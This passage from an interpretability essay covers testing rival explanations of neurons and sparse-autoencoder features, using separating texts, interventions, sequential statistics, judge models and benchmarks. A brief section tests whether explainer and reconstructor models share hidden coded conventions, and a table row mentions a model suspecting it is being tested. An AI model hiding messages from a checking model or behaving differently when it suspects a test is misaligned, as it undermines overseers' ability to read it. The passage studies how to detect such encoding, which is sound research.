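Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words and teaching people what they mean. They discuss an earlier study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people may be able to learn unfamiliar concepts, at least if they are experts. Hewitt and colleagues also suggest giving a new name to a neuron that tracks sentiment, to remind us that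 it may not track quite what we mean by "sentiment". They accept that existing words may be enough if we use enough of them, but think long descriptions would be hard to use and combine, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

### Do models converge on the same concepts?

Shared vocabulary would be less of a worry if capable models all arrived at concepts similar to ours. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines can do things that people can't, as AlphaZero already does in chess. They also discuss the opposing view, that the gap will close as models grow.

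Recent evidence about similarity between representations is mixed and mostly indirect. Dingeto found that simple linear readers of a model's activations stopped working after 1,500 more steps of training, but a linear map plus a constant shift restored them in all nine cases. The information was still present but had moved in activation space. Dingeto expects that similar maps would let readers transfer between models.

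SAEs trained on one model with different random starts often learn different features, which seems to count against convergence. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace part of the disagreement to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in some models' activations. Each SAE reconstructed this direction from a different set of features. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. When they removed the direction before training, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% across the affected models, but the share among all features stayed between 44% and 68%.

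These results come from comparing different SAEs for the same model, or one model at different times, so they don't show whether models from different companies have the same concepts. If those models do, it might be because they have found real similarities in the world, or because they learned from the same human writing. In the second case, two models could agree on a label and have the same blind spot.

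### Scorers from other model families

Using an explainer and a scorer from different families is therefore only a partial control, and it works best against conventions specific to one pair of models. Dingeto replaced the reconstructor in the toy NLAs with one that had never seen the original pair's text. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their influence. If the new reconstructor had simply been worse, the true claims should have lost influence too.

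The evidence from larger models is weaker. Denamganaï had an outside model paraphrase the NLA's text and found that the median paraphrase moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction for another conversation. But about 5% of the paraphrases moved it by more than 25%, and the outside model was another version of Qwen2.5-7B. The result is good evidence that the NLA didn't depend heavily on a code of its own, but it doesn't rule out habits that both models learned before the NLA existed.

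We could score the same neuron label with simulators from several model families. If "apologies" scored 1.00 with one simulator and 0.58 with another that did well on other labels, we could suspect that the two associated the word with different concepts. If it scored 0.85 with both, they might still be missing the same unnamed category. To look for such a category, we could show people or models texts that do and don't activate the neuron, without any label, and ask them to predict its activity on new texts. If they did better with these examples than with the best label, they would have learned something the label leaves out, even if they couldn't name it.

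## What the cases share and which tests would decide between explanations

The table sorts the rival explanations from the eight cases by kind. Some cases have two rows because they involved more than one set of rivals.

| Case | Rival explanations | Kind | Evidence that separates them | What remains tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | "Days of the week", or certain words after "on" | Input-separable | Texts written to fit the label, and a search for other activating texts | Vague labels, until someone says which texts they cover |
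| GPT-2 small features | Two plausible explanations of one feature | Input-separable | More windows on which the two predict different activity | Which is better, with only about ten windows |
| "Plural nouns" label | "Plural nouns", or "plural nouns in algebra" | Input-separable | Plural nouns in texts on other subjects | Which feature the label means, if it is true of several |
| "Colorado" neuron | Colorado and tornadoes, or words ending in "ado" | Input-separable | "Avocado" and "desperado" | Nothing, once someone runs the test |
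| Natural language autoencoders | The model suspects a test, or the prompt looks artificial | Input-separable | Realistic tests, and artificial-looking prompts from real users | Both, if the only evidence is a good reconstruction |
| The frog's cell | Small dark moving things, flies, or food | Input-separable, unless some responses count as errors | A moving pellet | All three, if errors are allowed |
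| "John" neuron | Adds the English word "John", or the idea of a man with that name | Effect-separable | Raising the neuron's effect in a French text | "Promotes John" and "suppresses the alternatives", judged by output alone |
| XOR network, unit U | An OR gate, or "P but not Q" | Effect-separable | Replacing U's activation with one from another input | Nothing between these two |
| XOR network, Alice and Bob | An OR gate, or an AND gate | Inseparable | None | Both |
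| Quine's rabbit | Rabbits, or undetached rabbit parts | Inseparable by behaviour | None that a speaker can supply | Both |
| Lewis's Karl (and Karla) | Dismissal is likely but mild, or less likely but dreaded | Inseparable by preferences | Perhaps evidence from the brain | The probability of dismissal |

In these cases, some text or intervention can separate every pair of rival explanations for units of real language models. Alice's and Bob's explanations are the only pair about a network that can't be separated, and a blogger designed that network to show that this can happen. So when two labels for a neuron tie, it is reasonable to assume at first that some text or intervention would separate them, and to look for it.

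### Stating the claim and its rivals

A researcher should first say whether a claim is about what triggers a neuron or what the neuron does. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives the example of a sentiment feature. The feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, amplifying it may make the model write more positively, or the model may rely on it when judging sentiment. Researchers can test the first claim with new text, but they have to alter the feature to test the other two.

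The next step is to write down the strongest competing explanations. He et al. describe a feature that Neuronpedia's default method had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that label did not activate the feature. Their own explainer labelled it much more narrowly, as the word "Hates" in film titles. Other explanations fall between these two in breadth, and the table shows what each predicts for four texts about imaginary films and ordinary likes and dislikes.

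| Text | "Third-person singular verbs" | "Such verbs in film titles" | "The word 'hates'" | "'Hates' in film titles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film *My Cat Hates Mondays* | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| She hates mushrooms | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The film *My Cat Loves Mondays* | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| She loves mushrooms | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

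The first text is the kind an explainer would be shown among the strongest activations, and all four explanations predict activity on it. The second and third texts are enough to separate all four, because no two explanations make the same pair of predictions about them. A fifth explanation, "the word 'Hates' with a capital letter", makes the same predictions as the last column for every text. To tell those two apart, we would need something like a dating profile that begins "Hates mushrooms".

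Only plausible rival explanations are worth testing. The earlier cases suggest several kinds: a broader and a narrower version of the label, its opposite (as with the neuron for "below" that was also active on "above"), a shared spelling, and a shared next word (as with "John").

Language model agents can do some of this work. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent writes several explanations of an SAE feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them over several rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also has its agents save the hypotheses they reject and count how many they have tested. The count matters because the more explanations an agent tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes by chance. If an agent tries 20 wrong explanations and each has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes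 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Testing where the predictions differ

Suppose two explanations disagree about one text in a thousand. A random sample of 1,000 texts will contain one such text on average, and there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it will contain none. Texts on which the explanations agree can't help decide between them, so, as with "2001", writing or searching for texts on which they disagree takes much less work than sampling at random.

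A few such texts can be strong evidence. Suppose the neuron sides with the true explanation on 90% of separating texts. (It may fail to do so on the rest because the activation is weak, or because the model that applies the explanation misreads the text.) If explanation $E_1$ is true, the chance that the neuron agrees with it on one of these texts is 0.9. If its rival $E_2$ is true, the chance is 0.1. Each text on which the neuron agrees with $E_1$ therefore favours $E_1$ by

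$$\frac{P(\text{agrees with } E_1 \mid E_1 \text{ true})}{P(\text{agrees with } E_1 \mid E_2 \text{ true})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9$$

Three texts that support $E_1$ favour it over $E_2$ by 9³, or 729 to 1. A text that supports $E_2$ cancels one of them, so four for $E_1$ and one for $E_2$ give the same odds. With either result, someone who began by thinking $E_2$ ten times as likely as $E_1$ should end up favouring $E_1$ by about 73 to 1. Finding three separating texts by random sampling would take about 3,000 texts.

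The calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Three sentences about the same film provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also compares only the two explanations we put into it. Suppose the feature above really responds to "Hates" with a capital letter, and we compare "the word 'hates'" with "'Hates' in film titles". Three ordinary sentences with a lower-case "hates" would leave the feature inactive and favour the film-title explanation by 729 to 1, although that explanation is wrong too. We therefore still need to check that the favoured explanation predicts activity well on texts where the two explanations agree, and to compare it with any new explanation that someone proposes.

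With ordinary statistics, checking the results repeatedly and stopping when the answer looks clear makes false positives more likely. Multiplying the ratios text by text avoids this problem. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains why, and links the method to a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised. If $E_2$ is true, the running product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often we check it. With 90% agreement, the product reaches 20 once the texts favouring $E_1$ outnumber those favouring $E_2$ by two, which takes 2.5 texts on average if $E_1$ is true. With 60% agreement, each text changes the product by a factor of only 1.5, so we need a lead of eight, which takes 40 texts on average.

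### Finding counterexamples

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 propose counterexamples in 2023, and newer methods search for them more systematically. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. A close negative is more likely than a random sentence to fit an explanation that is too broad, and so to refute it. They also write each explanation in separate components, so that it can describe a feature that responds to several things, and refine it through a branching series of revisions. These changes improved the explanations, and the close negatives revealed biases in existing methods.

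*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies the idea to features that seem to respond to reasoning. A language model proposes what a feature detects, based on the tokens and passages that most activate it. The model then tries to refute the proposal by looking for false positives, which are texts that activate the feature but contain no reasoning. It also looks for false negatives by paraphrasing the activating passages while keeping their reasoning the same. If a paraphrase no longer activates the feature, the feature was probably responding to the wording.

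That test would not fairly test the explanation "the word 'therefore'", because the paraphrase may have removed the word. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a control has to preserve whatever should make no difference to the feature if the claim is true. A feature for a grammatical contrast should still activate when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for a word need not. So the same paraphrase can be a counterexample to one explanation and no evidence against the other, which is another reason to write both down before testing.

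Writing test texts from a single explanation can miss its mistakes. In EleutherAI's example, a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a model writes texts to match the explanation "the word 'stop'". If it happens to write only sentences with "don't stop", every one will activate the feature and the explanation will seem correct. If the model were given both explanations and told to write sentences for which their predictions differ, the instructions would call for something like "bus stop". EleutherAI noted in 2024 that language models were not good at writing sentences that almost contain a concept. Current models may be better, and this is easy to check by reading the sentences before using them.

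### Changing one thing at a time

When a counterexample differs from the original text in several ways, we don't know which differences mattered. Paired inputs solve this by changing a single attribute. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made such pairs for features of image models. In one set, an image generator edited photographs of birds, for example by changing a solid breast pattern to a spotted one while keeping the same bird, pose and background. In another, it removed every umbrella or every car from a busy scene. A classifier checked the edits, and then the researchers did.

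They first matched features to attributes that people had labelled in ordinary photographs. Then they measured whether the matched features switched on or off as they should when the attribute changed. Their score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features for the attribute that the edit adds, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change in those for the attribute it removes. For example, suppose that in 100 pairs the features for "spotted" switch on 60 times and off 5 times, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.55. If those for "solid" switch off 50 times and on 5 times, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.45. The score is then 1, on a scale that goes up to 2.

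The paired test revealed faults that matching had missed. For one common type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, the match between features and labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the paired score peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature can track "spotted breast" across ordinary photographs by responding to a habitat or shape that birds with spotted breasts share. The edited photograph distinguishes this explanation from the original one. The paired score also fell to near zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, which two existing interpretability measures did not reliably distinguish from trained SAEs.

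This is easier with text, because replacing "minor" with "major", as in the sentence pairs of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, doesn't require an image generator. Changing a word may also change how natural a sentence is, so a test should use several pairs with different wording. The test by Klotz and colleagues changes the input, not the network, so it tests only claims about what triggers a neuron, although they describe it as causal.

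### Making a judge choose

A forced-choice test puts alternative descriptions side by side, which avoids comparing two noisy scores. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used this kind of test to evaluate groups of similar features. One language model wrote a description of each group. Another received that description and descriptions of ten single features, and had to pick the only feature that belonged to the group.

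| How the features were grouped | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| By people | 66.6% |
| By a language model, in groups of roughly similar size | 80.8% |
| At random | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The random groups did better than guessing, probably because the description of even a meaningless group mentions what its members respond to. So a result of 22% would not be evidence of a good group, even though it is more than double the rate for guessing.

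The test also compares descriptions only with other descriptions, so the judge could choose correctly every time even if all the descriptions were wrong about when the features are active. Patel and colleagues' second test avoids this problem by having the judge pick out the five of ten text passages that activated a feature in the group. The judge did about equally well with people's groups (81.8%) and the model's (81.7%), and worse with random ones (54.7%).

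*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses pairs of images in a similar way. GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can read images, receives an explanation of a feature and chooses which of two images activates the feature more. The researchers tested 1,000 features with five pairs each. The explanation can be a written description or a set of example images with no description, so the test can compare the two.

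To decide between two explanations of a neuron, we could show a judge both explanations, a separating text and the neuron's activation on that text, and ask which explanation fits better. The judge shouldn't know which explanation the researcher prefers, and should see them in both orders in case it favours whichever comes first. It should also be able to answer "neither", so that it doesn't have to choose the less bad explanation when both are wrong.

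### Controls and interventions

Before we prefer one explanation for its higher score, we need to know how much scores can differ when nothing relevant has changed. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) has three controls for this. One is the shuffled-explanation control that Chen also used. Another scores each feature's own description on a fresh draw of test texts, which shows how much the score depends on the draw. The last repeats the scoring on the original texts, which shows how much the judge's answers vary between runs. If repeating the test moves a score by 0.05, a lead of 0.05 is no reason to prefer an explanation. Rules that don't use the explanation, such as Chen's, should also fail on the chosen texts.

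Claims about effects also need controls. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search for the SAE feature that best fits a given target, and part of their score comes from amplifying that feature while a model writes. This part counts only the increase in target content beyond the stronger of two controls, the model's ordinary output and its output under random steering. Another part measures how well the feature separates texts about the target from contrasting ones. The benchmark separately records whether the model still follows its instructions and whether its text degenerates, since strong amplification can produce the target word along with nonsense.

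If the rival explanations are effect-separable, the deciding test has to alter the neuron in a way for which they predict different effects, within the limits that the "John" case showed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that any claim for an explanation should specify the inputs and interventions it covers. An explanation may hold when we swap about a tenth of a network's intermediate values for those from another input, but fail when we swap half of them. An average over one of these sets of interventions therefore does not support a claim about the other.

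Asiaee also calculates how many tests such a claim needs. If every test gives a result between 0 and 1, the number that guarantees an average within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with 95% confidence is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This gives 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. In Asiaee's experiments, methods that account for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests. The formula applies only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Asiaee provides other bounds for researchers who check the results as they come in.

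A researcher who finds a failure will want to look for more like it, but doing so inflates the measured failure rate. Suppose one intervention in 1,000 alters two particular neurons together, and the explanation fails only on these interventions. If half the tests are drawn from the full range of interventions and half from this kind, about 50% of them will fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the intervention's frequency under the original claim divided by its frequency in the tests. Here each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002, and the estimated failure rate returns to 0.1%. Researchers can therefore concentrate on cases where two rival explanations differ and still estimate how often each is wrong in general.

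In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies sequential testing to interventions on SAE features. The test compares the model's results with each feature switched on and off, and accumulates evidence until the researcher chooses to stop. A further step keeps the expected share of false discoveries across all tested features below 5%. On a task in which GPT-2 small must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, six of 89 candidate features passed, and five of the six already had published interpretations that fitted the task. An established statistical method recovered none from the same data.

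Passing this test means the model needs the feature for the task. It doesn't show which of two accounts of the feature's role is right, because both would usually predict that switching the feature off hurts performance. To decide between them, the sequential test would have to use interventions for which the two accounts predict different results.

The researcher should then report every explanation that the tests haven't ruled out. For the feature above, that might mean publishing both "'Hates' in film titles" and "'Hates' with a capital letter", along with the rejected labels, the texts that ruled them out, and a text that would distinguish the two remaining labels. Someone else could then quickly use that text to decide between them. If no test could separate the remaining explanations, as with Alice's and Bob's accounts, the researcher should report that too, so that nobody looks for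 one.

### Practising on known functions

The 729 to 1 ratio depends on the assumption that a neuron behaves as the true explanation predicts 90% of the time. We can measure that rate only on units whose true explanation we already know. Bills and colleagues included a set of such units, called "neuron puzzles", in their 2023 study, with a person's answers for comparison.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger collection, with more than 2,000 functions. Some operate on numbers, some rearrange letters, and some imitate neurons by returning a high value for words related to a topic, such as plants, or to either of two topics. Others have a built-in exception. For example, one function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in Asia. The explainer cannot see how a function works, so it chooses inputs, observes the outputs and then writes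 a description, sometimes with code meant to reproduce the function.

The best system, an agent that designed its own experiments, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture the general pattern and miss local details. These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models, but the benchmark's design is still instructive. A language model graded each verbal description by using it to pick the correct input-output pair out of three. The correct pair might be "Germany, Berlin" and the wrong ones "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". If the function gave a country's capital except for countries in Asia, the description "gives the capital" would pass this test, because Germany isn't in Asia. The researchers therefore also graded whether the explainer had identified the region where the function behaved differently.

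Even when the intended function is known, the outputs may match it only approximately. FIND used a language model, Vicuna, to simulate the topic neurons. Vicuna gave words that people associated with the topic an average value of 0.85, and unrelated words 0.08. An explainer could therefore describe the intended topic perfectly and still mispredict some outputs.

Newer benchmarks come closer to real networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to make a network with a known explanation. One is to compile a simple program into the network's weights. The other is to train a network normally while using interventions to force it to follow a chosen algorithm. For SAEs, Chanin used an artificial model with 16,384 known features, some arranged in a hierarchy and some correlated, to check whether popular measures of SAE quality reflect how well an SAE recovers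 those features. The features are random directions with no meaning in words, so researchers can use the model to test whether an SAE has found them, but not whether a label describes them.

Success on any of these may not transfer to neurons that no one designed. A designer starts from a description and builds a unit to match it, so a short, accurate description certainly exists, which may not be true of an ordinary neuron. The designer also chooses topics that have names, which an explainer trained on the same language can easily guess. And designed units usually have one or two clear functions, whereas a trained neuron may have a main function, several related ones and some weak activity left over from training.

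A known explanation may not be the only correct one. If someone compiled Alice's algorithm into the blog's three-unit network, Bob's account would still pass every test of that network, but a benchmark that treated Alice's algorithm as the only correct answer would mark Bob's wrong. Training a network to follow an algorithm makes that algorithm a good explanation of the network but doesn't rule out others.

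We could use experts' conclusions about real networks instead of designed networks, but those conclusions can be wrong or incomplete. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that agents' apparent agreement with explanations written by people can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. *SAEScientist-Bench* compares its agents with an expert's choice of features, which scores 85.56 overall. Since the expert scores 100 by definition on one of the three parts, the average on the other two is about 78 out of 100. An agent that disagrees with the expert might therefore have found a better feature.

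Calibration is still useful if we treat its results as a best case. Suppose designed neurons match the true explanation on 90% of separating texts, but other neurons match it on only 60% or 70%. The same three texts agreeing with an explanation would then be much weaker evidence for it when no one designed the neuron.

| How often the neuron sides with the true explanation | Odds after three agreeing texts |
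|---|---|
| 90% | 729 to 1 |
| 80% | 64 to 1 |
| 70% | 12.7 to 1 |
| 60% | 3.4 to 1 |

A researcher who doesn't know which row applies can report the odds for several rows, or keep adding separating texts until the odds clearly favor one explanation even in the bottom row. At 60%, a lead of 17 texts puts the odds above 729 to 1.
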